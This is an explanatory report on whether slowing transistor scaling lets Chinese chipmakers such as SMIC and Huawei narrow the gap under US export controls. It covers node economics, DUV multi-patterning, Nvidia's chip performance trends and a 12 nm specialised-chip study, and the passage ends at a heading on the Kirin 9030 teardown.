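# Slowing transistor scaling and the catch-up of lagging chipmakers under export controls

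## Chip generations, lithography and the controls on China

Transistor scaling means making the switches on a computer chip smaller, so that more of them fit on the same piece of silicon. For half a century it was the main source of faster and cheaper computing, but each new generation now brings a smaller improvement than it once did. This matters for export controls, which the United States and its allies have used since 2019 to try to keep China from buying or making the best chips for artificial intelligence. If the leading chipmakers are slowing down, firms with older equipment may be able to narrow the gap.

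The two Chinese firms that matter most here are Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Huawei. SMIC runs the country's most advanced processor factories. Huawei, a telecoms and electronics group, designs AI chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon and has come to rely on SMIC to make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, along with chips for most other designers. According to Fudzilla (2025), TSMC took more than 70% of the world's contract-chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest patterns, and no other company sells a complete one.

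### What a node is

A factory builds many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A die's transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre, and chipmakers raise it in generations called nodes.

Node names such as "7 nm" (nanometres, or billionths of a metre) once referred to lengths on the chip. Samuel Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, traces the names to two lengths that used to be about equal. One was the length of the gate, the part of a transistor that turns the current on and off. The other was half the pitch of the metal wiring, where pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. Each generation made both about 30% smaller, which roughly halved a circuit's area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and doubled density.

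In the mid-1990s, gate length and half-pitch began to diverge. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. When Intel reached its 22 nm node in 2011, the gates measured 26 nm and the half-pitch 40 nm. The industry's road map for 5 nm chips put the gates 48 nm apart and the wires 36 nm apart. A node name is now only a label, and companies can use the same name for different dimensions. Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) that the process TSMC sold as 10 nm had dimensions closer to Intel's 14 nm.

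### Why shrinking stopped improving everything at once

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. This is Moore's law, and it describes only the number of components. The extra transistors were so valuable because of scaling rules that the engineer Robert Dennard published in 1974. Under these rules, shrinking a transistor in every dimension and lowering its voltage by the same factor improves speed, power and cost together.

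In *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography*, Rieger (2019) calculates the gains from shrinking a circuit's dimensions to 0.7 of their old size. The smaller circuit has less capacitance, so it moves less charge each time it switches. It therefore switches in 0.7 of the time, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency. With voltage also reduced to 0.7 of its old value, power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. The circuit also takes up half the area, so it costs half as much if a square millimetre of finished silicon costs the same as before. Multiplying these gains (1.4 × 2 × 2) gives 5.6 times the performance per watt per dollar from one generation. The chip runs no hotter, because power per circuit falls as fast as area.

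The voltage rule failed first. A transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and this leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on. The rate of growth depends on temperature, which does not fall as transistors shrink. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained that leakage had set a minimum threshold voltage, and that supply voltages had hardly fallen from the 130 nm node onward. If the voltage stays constant in Rieger's example, power per circuit becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, about what it was before the shrink. Each square millimetre now holds twice as many circuits, so it produces twice as much heat. Processors reached roughly 100 watts per square centimetre at the 65 nm node, close to the most that cooling could remove, and in the late 2000s chipmakers stopped raising clock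 speeds.

The cost per transistor has also been falling more slowly. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* compares TSMC's introductory wafer prices, which are approximate for the older nodes, with transistor density. The price of a billion transistors fell by nearly two-thirds in seven years, from $6.87 at 90 nm in 2004 to $2.46 at 28 nm in 2011. Over the next twelve years it fell by slightly less than half, to $1.31 on the improved 3 nm process of 2023, and it rose at 5 nm along the way. Milind Shah of Google found that the cost per transistor has been flat since 28 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds slight improvement up to 3 nm, then an increase at N2, TSMC's 2 nm process, and at its successor A16. Reported wafer prices are consistent with that increase. Fudzilla put a 3 nm wafer at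 about $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer at more than $30,000, so the 2 nm process would need over 50% more transistors per square millimetre to keep the price per transistor the same.

Rieger measures progress in general-purpose processors by a circuit's performance per watt per dollar. This rose by a factor of 7 to 10 every two years between 1995 and 2000, and by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7 between 2010 and 2017. Graphics processors probably did better, since they gained more from changes in design. Rieger also points out that the factor was only about 2.9 before the early 1990s, so the rapid gains of the late 1990s may have been the exception.

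### What a lithography machine does

A lithography machine is a kind of projector. It shines light through a patterned plate, called a photomask, and its optics project a smaller image of the pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Developing the coating leaves a stencil, and a plasma then etches the silicon through the gaps. The factory repeats these steps for each layer of the chip.

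The wavelength of the light limits how close together the lines can be. The finest pitch that a single exposure can print is half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, with water between the lens and the wafer, so their limit is about 71 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. The first generation has a numerical aperture of 0.33 and a limit of about 20 nm.

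The 36 nm wiring on the road map for 5 nm chips lies between those two limits. An EUV machine can print it in one exposure, while a DUV machine needs several coarser steps, a technique called multi-patterning. Wu and Zheng (2023) note in *Thoughts on China's Integrated Circuit Chip Manufacturing in the Post-Moore Era* that repeated DUV exposures carried the industry from 22 nm to 7 nm, and that EUV became standard at 5 nm. They write that a 5 nm chip is possible in theory without EUV. The industry chose EUV because of yield (the share of dies that work) and cost, even though each machine costs around $150 million, according to Stratechery.

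### What an AI chip consists of

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kind descends from the graphics processing unit (GPU). This arithmetic divides easily into many small calculations that can run at the same time, so a designer who cannot make each arithmetic unit faster can add more units instead, provided that data reaches them quickly enough.

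An AI accelerator's computing units sit on one or more logic dies, the part that needs the most advanced node. Next to the logic is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies. Both sit in a package that supplies power and wiring. High-speed links connect the packages, because training a large AI model takes many accelerators working together.

Chipmakers once paid little attention to packaging. Chiang recalls that in 2009 the wires on a circuit board had a pitch of 110 micrometres and had barely improved in twenty years, while TSMC could easily make wires on silicon a thousand times finer. Because of the coarse wiring, the GPU and its memory had to be placed far apart. In his simulation, driving signals over that distance carried a penalty of about 30% in speed and 60% in power. His solution was to mount the processor and memory side by side on a slab of silicon, called an interposer,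 with fine wires running between them. TSMC calls this CoWoS.

### The controls up to the end of 2024

In 2020, *Why AI Chips Matter*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that coordinated controls by the United States and its allies could keep China from making state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade. Governments introduced those controls in stages, and the early ones had gaps.

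In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to seek a licence to sell to the company. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* recounts that Huawei responded by replacing American chips with HiSilicon designs made in foreign factories. In May 2020 the department extended the controls to HiSilicon chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and in August to all chips made that way for Huawei. TSMC cut ties with the company. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, but in early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million that year.

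Controls on EUV machines came about differently because American companies do not sell them. According to CSIS, ASML was ready to ship the machines to China when, in early 2020, the Trump administration reportedly reached an informal agreement with the Dutch government to withhold the export licence.

The US Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, but the terms were surprisingly weak. The department would presumptively deny licences only for equipment "uniquely required" for nodes of 10 nm and below. Hardly any equipment besides EUV fits that description, because most of the tools used to make 14 nm chips can also make 7 nm chips. Suppliers made this point in their applications and often got the licences. SMIC was selling simple 7 nm chips by July 2022 at the latest, and in August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a far more complex 7 nm processor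 made by SMIC.

On October 7, 2022, the United States shifted its export controls from individual companies to China as a whole. The new rules covered advanced AI chips, the tools for making them, spare parts, and the help of American engineers. CSIS describes the aim as pushing Chinese manufacturing back to a level before 14 nm. Nvidia soon complied with the chip rule by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, until the rules of October 2023 stopped those sales.

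The United States needed allies to make its tool restrictions work, because Dutch and Japanese firms could otherwise have sold China much of what American firms could not. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* describes an unpublished understanding between the three governments in January 2023, after which the Netherlands and Japan adopted limits on chipmaking tools. Both countries resisted copying the American rules on how customers use the tools and on what their own citizens may do for Chinese factories.

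The last package of the period came on December 2, 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists controls on 24 more types of tool and 140 additions to the Entity List. The rules also restricted HBM for the first time, including foreign-made HBM under American jurisdiction, and covered software that lets less advanced machines produce advanced chips. By then American officials were clearly trying to block workarounds for EUV as well as EUV itself.

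### The case that slower scaling helps those behind

In 2009, Chiang told TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, that Moore's law was nearing its limit and that the company should look for gains in the whole system. He asked for 400 engineers and $100 million for a packaging project, and Chang agreed at once. In simulations, placing memory beside a GPU gave almost the same benefit as two generations of chipmaking, and the interposer needed only a process three generations old. Chiang says this was true for graphics chips and very little else. At first the only customer ordered 50 wafers a month, and colleagues treated the project as a joke. AI has since created a very large market for these chips.

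The claim that slower scaling could help China catch up came later. Chu and Shen's *China could enhance its position in post-Moore's Law era* attributes it to Chiang, who was then a director of SMIC, which is a reason to discount it a little. Fudzilla's *Chinese chipmakers could be boosted in post-Moore's Law* (2017) gives more of the reasoning, which was that Moore's law would reach its physical limits within a decade and Chinese firms should prepare for what came next. Chiang later became SMIC's vice-chairman and advised Chinese firms to use packaging to make up for their weaker nodes, as Pan reported in *SMIC urges China's chipmakers to embrace advanced packaging*. In 2023 he said again, in Nikkei Asia's *The great nanometer chip race*, that the slowdown would probably give China an opening.

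Nikkei Asia's own evidence for this was that Intel's lead over SMIC had shrunk from four or five years to about three. That comparison is a poor test because Intel was no longer the leader. TSMC and Samsung were already producing 3 nm chips, and Chiang himself thinks Intel had stumbled. Packaging is also a doubtful way for a follower to catch up, since TSMC adopted it first and can combine it with better transistors.

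Wu and Zheng also see a chance for China to narrow the gap, but they would rather the country have a 55 nm production line it basically controls than a 14 nm line that depends entirely on imported tools and materials.

Stratechery reached the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. Chip controls make sense, it argued in October 2023, only if Moore's law continues, because the chips of five or ten years' time will then be much better and a China without EUV will fall further behind. On that view EUV is the restriction that counts, and a 7 nm phone chip made with DUV should have surprised nobody. The catch-up argument accepts the condition and denies that it holds. Set out in full, it has five premises:

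1. Each new node now adds less than the one before.
2. Chipmakers with older tools can come within a node or two of the leaders.
3. More silicon can cover the remaining gap, through stacked dies, larger packages or a greater number of chips.
4. Chinese firms can make such chips in quantity, which takes good yields, enough factory capacity and a supply of HBM.
5. The lead that export controls protect therefore erodes, and AI chips already in use keep their value for longer.

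## How slower node gains change the size of a lead

There are two ways to measure how far one chipmaker is behind another, and slower progress affects them differently. The lag is the number of years between the date when the leader reached some level and the date when the follower reaches it. The performance ratio is how many times better the leader's product is than the follower's on the same date. If the leader improves at a steady rate, a simple formula connects them:

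ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The leader's performance advantage is 2 raised to the number of times its performance has doubled since it was where the follower is now. If the leader's products double in performance every two years, a five-year lead gives it an advantage of 2^(5/2), or about 5.7 times. If doubling takes four years, the same lead gives an advantage of only 2.4 times. If it takes 1.43 years, which is one estimate for Nvidia's chips, the advantage is about 11 times.

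The formula can also convert a performance gap into a lag in years. A follower whose chip performs half as well as the leader's is two years behind if performance doubles every two years, and nine years behind if it doubles every nine. A long lag can therefore be a small handicap, and a claim that a country is "five years behind" is hard to interpret without a doubling time.

Suppose the leader has been doubling every two years, the follower is five years behind, and the leader now slows to one doubling every four years. For the next five years, the follower repeats the doublings that the leader made at the two-year pace. Its lag stays at five years, but the ratio falls from 5.7 to 2.4, because the leader adds 1.25 doublings in that time and the follower adds 2.5. If the follower also slows to four years per doubling once it reaches the harder nodes, the lag stays at five years and the ratio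 at 2.4. If it keeps doubling every two years, the lag shrinks by a year each year and disappears after another five.

Slower progress makes a fixed lag less of a disadvantage, but it shortens the lag only if the follower avoids the slowdown. It is hard to argue that a follower in transistors would avoid it. Leakage, heat and the difficulty of printing finer lines slowed the leaders, and a follower meets the same obstacles at the same dimensions, with worse tools if the export controls work. Its main advantage is that it knows which solutions succeeded.

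### What TSMC's recent nodes have added

TSMC publishes the gains it expects from each node. In the table, the N5 figures come from a 2019 abstract in TSMC's *Logic*, and the rest come from TSMC's technology pages. The speed and power columns are alternatives, since a designer can run the new transistors at higher speed for the same power or at lower power for the same speed.

| Step | Logic density per area of silicon | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
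|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 3× | up to 30% higher | 55% lower |
| N7 to N5 | 1.84× | 15% higher | 30% lower |
| N5 to N3E | 1.6× | 20% higher | over 30% lower |
| N3E to N2P | 1.2× | 18% higher | 36% lower |
| N2 to A14 (planned for 2028) | over 1.2× | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower |

N3E and N2P are the improved versions of N3 and N2 that most customers use or will use. TSMC also sold a 10 nm process between N16 and N7, so the first row covers two steps of about 1.7 times each. Counted that way, density gains stayed large until N3 and then fell sharply.

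The slowdown in density gains is clearer when measured over time. TSMC scheduled N5 for volume production in the first half of 2020, and AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* put N3E in the middle of 2023. Logic density rose 1.6 times in those three-odd years, a pace that doubles it in just under five years. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, with logic up to 20% denser than N3E's. At that pace, density doubles about every nine years, and a leader's chips would be about 1.5 times as dense as those of a follower five years behind. Placing SMIC on this scale requires densities measured in teardowns, because its node names are also just labels.

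Complete chips shrink even less than their logic. AnandTech says TSMC's "chip density" figure assumes 50% logic, 30% SRAM (the memory built into a processor) and 20% analog circuits. An N3E memory cell is the same size as an N5 cell (AnandTech, *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*), so from N5 to N3E a mixed chip became only about 1.3 times denser while its logic became 1.6 times denser. A mixed chip is 1.15 times denser on N2P than on N3E. TSMC's target for A16, which brings power in through the back of the wafer, is at most 1.10 times the density of N2P.

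Power savings have shown little sign of decline, unlike density gains. Each of the last three steps in production cut power by roughly 30%. TSMC's 2024 abstract on N2 gives a 30% saving over N3, so the two steps from N5 to N2 roughly halved the power a given circuit needs over about five and a half years. The premise that node gains are slowing therefore holds for density but is weaker for energy, which matters a lot for AI chips because heat limits how much arithmetic fits in a package. These figures come from the company selling the process, and some are upper limits.

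### How fast whole chips have improved

Nvidia's products have improved much faster than the nodes they use. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure over time. A straight line here means steady exponential growth, and if it rises by β per year, the measure doubles every ln 2 ÷ β years.

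They found the following doubling times across all 102 chips:

| Measure | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.43 |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 1.67 |
| Memory capacity | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 |
| Price at release | 5.03 |
| Rated power | 15 |

The number of bits is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies and adds. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and neural networks still work well with them.

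These rates imply very different handicaps for the same lag. A follower five years behind on every measure would be 11 times behind in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 2.8 times behind in memory bandwidth. On a job that mostly waits for data from memory, the smaller number is the better guide. (Memory has improved faster in Nvidia's best chip of each year, doubling about every 2.7 years.)

The 1.43-year figure is based on peak speeds from Nvidia's documents, which real programs seldom reach. Nvidia's GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the 32-bit speed for earlier chips. From 2017 they count the speed of Tensor Cores, new units that multiply small matrices in one go. Together the two changes raised 16-bit performance by roughly a factor of ten within a few years, and the fitted line spreads this one-time jump over the whole period.

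Epoch AI, a research group, has published a lower growth estimate of 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, in Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Epoch's data include many devices from other makers, and its analysis separates Tensor Cores from the older arithmetic units. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the less common devices, and that the two kinds of unit belong in one trend because they compete for the same space on a die. Their approach seems better for judging what an AI developer can buy. But the disagreement matters, because a five-year lag means a 4.5-fold gap in performance at Epoch's rate instead of an 11-fold gap.

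Del Sozzo and colleagues reject a third and much faster estimate, known as Huang's law after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. One version compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip half of its multiplications because they involve zeros. They object that a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one and that the number of bits cannot keep falling, so the rate is a poor guide to future gains.

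Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and skipping zeros accounts for another factor of two. Roughly correcting for both leaves a gain of about 130 times and a doubling time of 1.1 years. That is still shorter than 1.43 years because the comparison starts just before Tensor Cores arrived.

### Where the speed came from

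Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has twice broken down the gain in single-chip performance by source. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) covers the gain of about 1,000 times over the ten years from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. A later talk in Singapore, published in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), extends the account to the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia launched in 2024, for a total gain of 5,000 times. The factors in each column multiply to the total.

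| Source of the gain | Ten years to the H100 | Twelve years to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Better process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× | 2× |
| A second die in the package | none | 2× |

Dally gave no number for complex instructions in the later talk, so the 13 is the total divided by the other factors. Both columns mix number formats, as Huang's law does. That is acceptable in a history of where the speed came from, but neither total should go into the lag formula.

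Number formats made such a difference because multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of bits. According to Dally's slides, multiplying two 32-bit integers on a 45 nm process takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. The 8-bit multiplier also needs about a twelfth of the area.

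Complex instructions save energy by spreading the preparation for each instruction over more operations. Before a GPU calculates anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules on the same 45 nm basis. A simple instruction then does one multiplication and one addition for 1.5 picojoules, so preparation uses nearly all the energy. A Tensor Core instruction needs the same 30 picojoules of preparation but does 128 operations for another 110 picojoules. The energy per operation, including preparation, falls from about 16 picojoules to about 1.1, a factor of 14, which is close to the 12.5 in Dally's table.

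The second die is a simpler gain, which Dally cheerfully described as cheating a little. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, called the reticle limit. Nvidia's dies had already reached that limit, so in Blackwell it joined two dies of that size and sold them as one GPU.

Process improvement contributed only a small part of the total, and its pace was almost the same in both accounts. Gains of 2.5 times in ten years and three times in twelve both mean a doubling about every 7.6 years. A follower that was five years behind in process but matched everything else would trail by a factor of about 1.6.

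That number probably understates the follower's disadvantage. Dally measures the process by performance per watt, and notes that the metal wiring pitch shrank slightly less than threefold between 28 nm and 4 nm, although the node names suggest sevenfold. But Tensor Cores also need space, which denser nodes provided, so some of the gain he credits to design depended on the process. Dally also works for a company that sells designs and outsources manufacturing. Rahman gives more credit to rising transistor counts and better manufacturing, alongside specialised design.

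Other accounts also attribute the gains to more than better manufacturing. In *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, Liang (2025), of the chip designer MediaTek, estimates that better manufacturing used to make general-purpose processors about 100 times faster per decade, while a single AI chip might become 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

### What a follower can copy

Shorter number formats, matrix instructions and sparsity are design choices that do not require an EUV machine. A competitor can read about them in Nvidia's documents and build its own versions, as the American designer AMD has done. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best chip was 5.1 times faster than AMD's in 16-bit arithmetic in 2017, the year Tensor Cores appeared. AMD introduced its own matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 1.12 times faster than Nvidia's.

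AMD is only a partial test of the catch-up argument, because TSMC makes its chips on advanced nodes, as it does Nvidia's. AMD also caught up unevenly, and Nvidia was still 7.15 times ahead in 32-bit arithmetic in 2025. AMD's faster chips did little to change Nvidia's market position, partly because Nvidia's CUDA software works better and more programs support it. A Chinese designer would face the same software problem.

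Copying also closes the design gap only once. After that, the follower still has the older process and must match whatever the leader adds next. The leader may also struggle to add more, because several of the sources of improvement in Dally's account are nearly used up. A four-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit. Preparation takes about 11% of the energy of a matrix instruction in Nvidia's current GPUs, so removing it would gain little. Dally still sees room for cheaper arithmetic, for skipping more zeros and for better memory circuits, but Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the past rates of improvement will continue.

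The B300, Nvidia's top chip of 2025, shows both the slowdown and how Nvidia got around it. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that it performs 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, and Dally's slides give 2 quadrillion for the H100 of 2022. That is 2.25 times as much in three years, but the B300 has two dies and the H100 has one, so each die is only about 1.1 times as fast. The B300's advantage looks much larger in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support. Nvidia's slides at Hot Chips (2025), an engineering conference, list 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and four times the H100 generation's speed per square millimetre. Most of that gain comes from using the shorter format and devoting more of the chip to it.

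At 8 bits, the speed of Nvidia's chips doubled every 2.6 years from the H100 to the B300. At that pace, a follower five years behind would trail by a factor of 3.9. Two chips are a poor basis for a trend, though, and the next generation, Rubin, is a larger step despite slower node gains. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that Rubin performs 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, again without sparsity. That is more than three times the B300's speed, even though both chips have two dies of the maximum size. Rubin moves to TSMC's 3 nm process, but even 1.6 times denser logic would account for only about half of the gain. Nvidia also moved the circuits for external links onto separate, smaller dies, which left more room for arithmetic.

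As the easy design gains run out, the leader's progress should slow, and a given lag should mean a smaller performance gap. But the remaining gains will depend more on denser transistors, more silicon and faster memory, which export controls make hard for Chinese firms to get.

### Specialised chips on a 12 nm process

If design matters more than process, a good enough design on an old node should beat an ordinary design on a new one. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, tests this with 12 nm technology. It uses 12 nm partly because the American restrictions begin below that node. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips, so a 12 nm limit is stricter than the one China faces.

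The article first estimates what a newer node is worth when the design stays the same. It divides a program's running time into the share that waits for memory, the share that the speed of arithmetic limits, and the share lost to other delays. If r is each share and s is how much faster the new chip does that part, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ (r_memory/s_memory + r_arithmetic/s_arithmetic + r_delay/s_delay)

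Going from 12 nm to 3 nm fits 6.7 times as much arithmetic into the same area and runs it 2.165 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up by 14.5 times. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because chips made on an old node can use the same memory. In the article's model, a program like a language model spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 10% on delays and 26% on memory. Because the memory time doesn't shrink, the total speedup stays below four times, and the article's estimate is 2.9 times. For a move from 7 nm to 3 nm, the estimate is 1.45 times.

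This is the best quantitative support for the catch-up argument so far, but the result depends heavily on the shares of time assigned to arithmetic and memory. If arithmetic took 90% of the time and memory 10%, the same formula would give a speedup of about six for 12 nm to 3 nm. The shares come from older benchmark programs, and the article uses BERT, a much smaller model, to represent large language models. The formula's predictions of the A100's advantage over its predecessor were within 20% for most complete programs, but it predicted 1.8 times for a recommendation system that actually gained 1.2 times. Assuming equal memory is reasonable for isolating the effect of the node, but less realistic for Chinese firms, which also face controls on HBM.

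The second part of the article describes a chip called Galileo. It drops features that neural networks rarely need, such as 64-bit arithmetic, and has many small tiles that send data to one another before they are asked for it. The arithmetic units therefore spend less time idle. The article compares two versions with Nvidia's GPUs on a standard set of AI programs:

| | First 12 nm design | Nvidia A100 (7 nm) | Second 12 nm design | Nvidia H100 (5 nm) |
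|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Average speed when running trained models | 2.5× the A100 | – | 1.4× the H100 | – |
| Average speed in training | 2.2× the A100 | – | 1.1× the H100 | – |

The first design wins clearly with a much smaller die, and the second wins narrowly with the largest die a lithography machine can expose. Both use three to seven times less energy for the same work.

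Nobody has built either chip, however. Their speeds come from simulation and their energy figures from component models, while the Nvidia figures come from published results and runs on real hardware. The H100 in the comparison is also a 350-watt version with a peak of 756 trillion operations per second, whereas Dally's slides describe a 700-watt version with about 1,000 trillion. Against the 700-watt version, the average advantage in training would probably disappear. The second design already loses to the H100 when training BERT, because Nvidia's chip switches to 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work. The article reasonably argues that Galileo could do the same, but Nvidia could also adopt some of Galileo's techniques. The comparison covers training on a single machine, and the article acknowledges that software is a serious obstacle for any new design.

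The result shows that GPUs leave much of their performance unused, and that a designer with an older process can recover some of it. At 12 nm, though, the second design has no room left to grow on one die, and it was aimed at a chip from 2022. The B300 has almost four times the design's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. To close that gap, a follower needs denser transistors or more silicon.

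## Making dense chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography

China's chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines, so they have to make denser transistors with DUV machines. The second premise of the catch-up argument is that they can come within a node or two of the leaders by doing so. The leaders first reached 7 nm with DUV. A month after the Mate 60 Pro appeared, James judged in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that SMIC could use DUV to reach 5 nm and possibly 3 nm, with lower yields and higher costs.

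### What one exposure can print

A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature a lithography machine can print. For evenly spaced lines, that feature is half the pitch:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The coefficient k1 covers everything besides the light and the lens, such as the coating on the wafer and the design of the mask. ASML puts the physical limit of k1 at 0.25, and chipmakers try to get close to it, partly by using software to improve how the mask prints.

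The 71 nm limit on pitch for the best DUV machines assumes a k1 of 0.25. Factories need some margin, so a k1 of about 0.28 is more practical. This gives a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40 nm, and a pitch of about 80 nm.

A single EUV exposure prints lines only about three times closer together than a single DUV exposure, although EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter. This is because EUV machines have a smaller numerical aperture than DUV machines, and factories do not run them as close to their limit. Even a 28 nm pitch is hard for EUV without multi-patterning, according to the lithography blogger chentfred in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*.

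### How spacers multiply the lines

The tightest layers of a 7 nm chip have pitches of 40 nm or less. To make them with DUV, a factory prints lines at a coarser pitch and then uses thin films to create more lines between them. Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) goes as follows:

1. The machine prints parallel ridges, called mandrels, with a pitch of 80 nm.
2. The factory coats the ridges and the gaps between them with an even film.
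3. A plasma etches straight down. It clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the side walls of the ridges, as thin strips called spacers.
4. A chemical that attacks only the mandrels removes them. Each mandrel leaves two spacers behind, so there are now twice as many lines, with a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The factory uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) uses the first spacers as new mandrels and repeats the film deposition and etching. Each printed line becomes four, and the pitch falls to 20 nm. In both methods the new lines form against the old ones, so the machine never has to place a second set of lines exactly between the first. The width of each line depends on film thickness, which factories can control very well.

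But the method can leave uneven gaps between lines, an error engineers call pitchwalk. *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS* (2019) examines test patterns that start at a pitch of 128 nm and end at 32 nm. For the final lines and gaps to all be 16 nm wide, the mandrels have to be 48 nm wide. If the mandrels come out at 50 nm, the final gaps measure 18, 16, 14 and 16 nm in a repeating pattern, so a 2 nm error in the first step becomes a difference of up to 4 nm between gaps that should be identical.

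A second problem is that the spacers form long unbroken lines, while a circuit needs short pieces of wire. The factory has to cut the lines or block parts of them with further masks, and nothing aligns these masks automatically. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) explains that when such a mask lands slightly to one side, the edges it defines move but those defined by spacers don't, so a feature with one edge of each kind comes out too wide or too narrow. If two masks each miss their target by a typical 2 nm, independently of each other, the features they define are typically √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 nm, out of place relative to one another, which is a large error when the gap between two lines is 16 nm.

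A single layer can need several masks. In October 2024, SMIC applied for a patent on a way to make lines with a 24 nm pitch. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred counts up to five masks for this method: one to print the mandrels and four to cut and block the lines. SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker that works closely with Huawei, has patented a similar method for a 28 nm pitch that needs only three masks because it restricts where designers may break a line.

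Each mask adds a round of printing and etching, which takes machine time and can ruin dies through dust or misalignment. These losses compound, so if each extra round spoiled only 0.5% of the dies, 30 extra rounds would spoil 14% of them. (These figures are illustrative, not SMIC's actual yields.) Multi-patterning therefore makes a DUV factory slower and more expensive long before it reaches the 20 nm limit.

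### From N+1 to N+3

SMIC uses the names N+1, N+2 and N+3, rather than nanometre figures, for its processes beyond 14 nm, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026). The article also reports a claim by SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng that Chinese logic chips now perform like 7 nm and 5 nm chips.

Most of what outsiders know about these processes comes from companies that buy the products and take them apart, the best known of which is TechInsights, in Ottawa. Clarke reports in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that TechInsights classed N+1 as a 7 nm process because of the height of its circuit cells, although its fins, gates and wires were further apart than usual.

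N+2 appeared in August 2023 in the Kirin 9000s, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights measured the die at 107 square millimetres and found that its gate, fin and wiring pitches were those of a 7 nm chip. When Huawei launched a laptop with a new processor in May 2025, there were rumours that SMIC had made it on a 5 nm process. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that SMIC had used N+2 again.

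N+3 reached the market in late 2025, in the Kirin 9030 and 9030 Pro processors of Huawei's Mate 80 phones. It came a little over two years after N+2.

### What the Kirin 9030 teardown found

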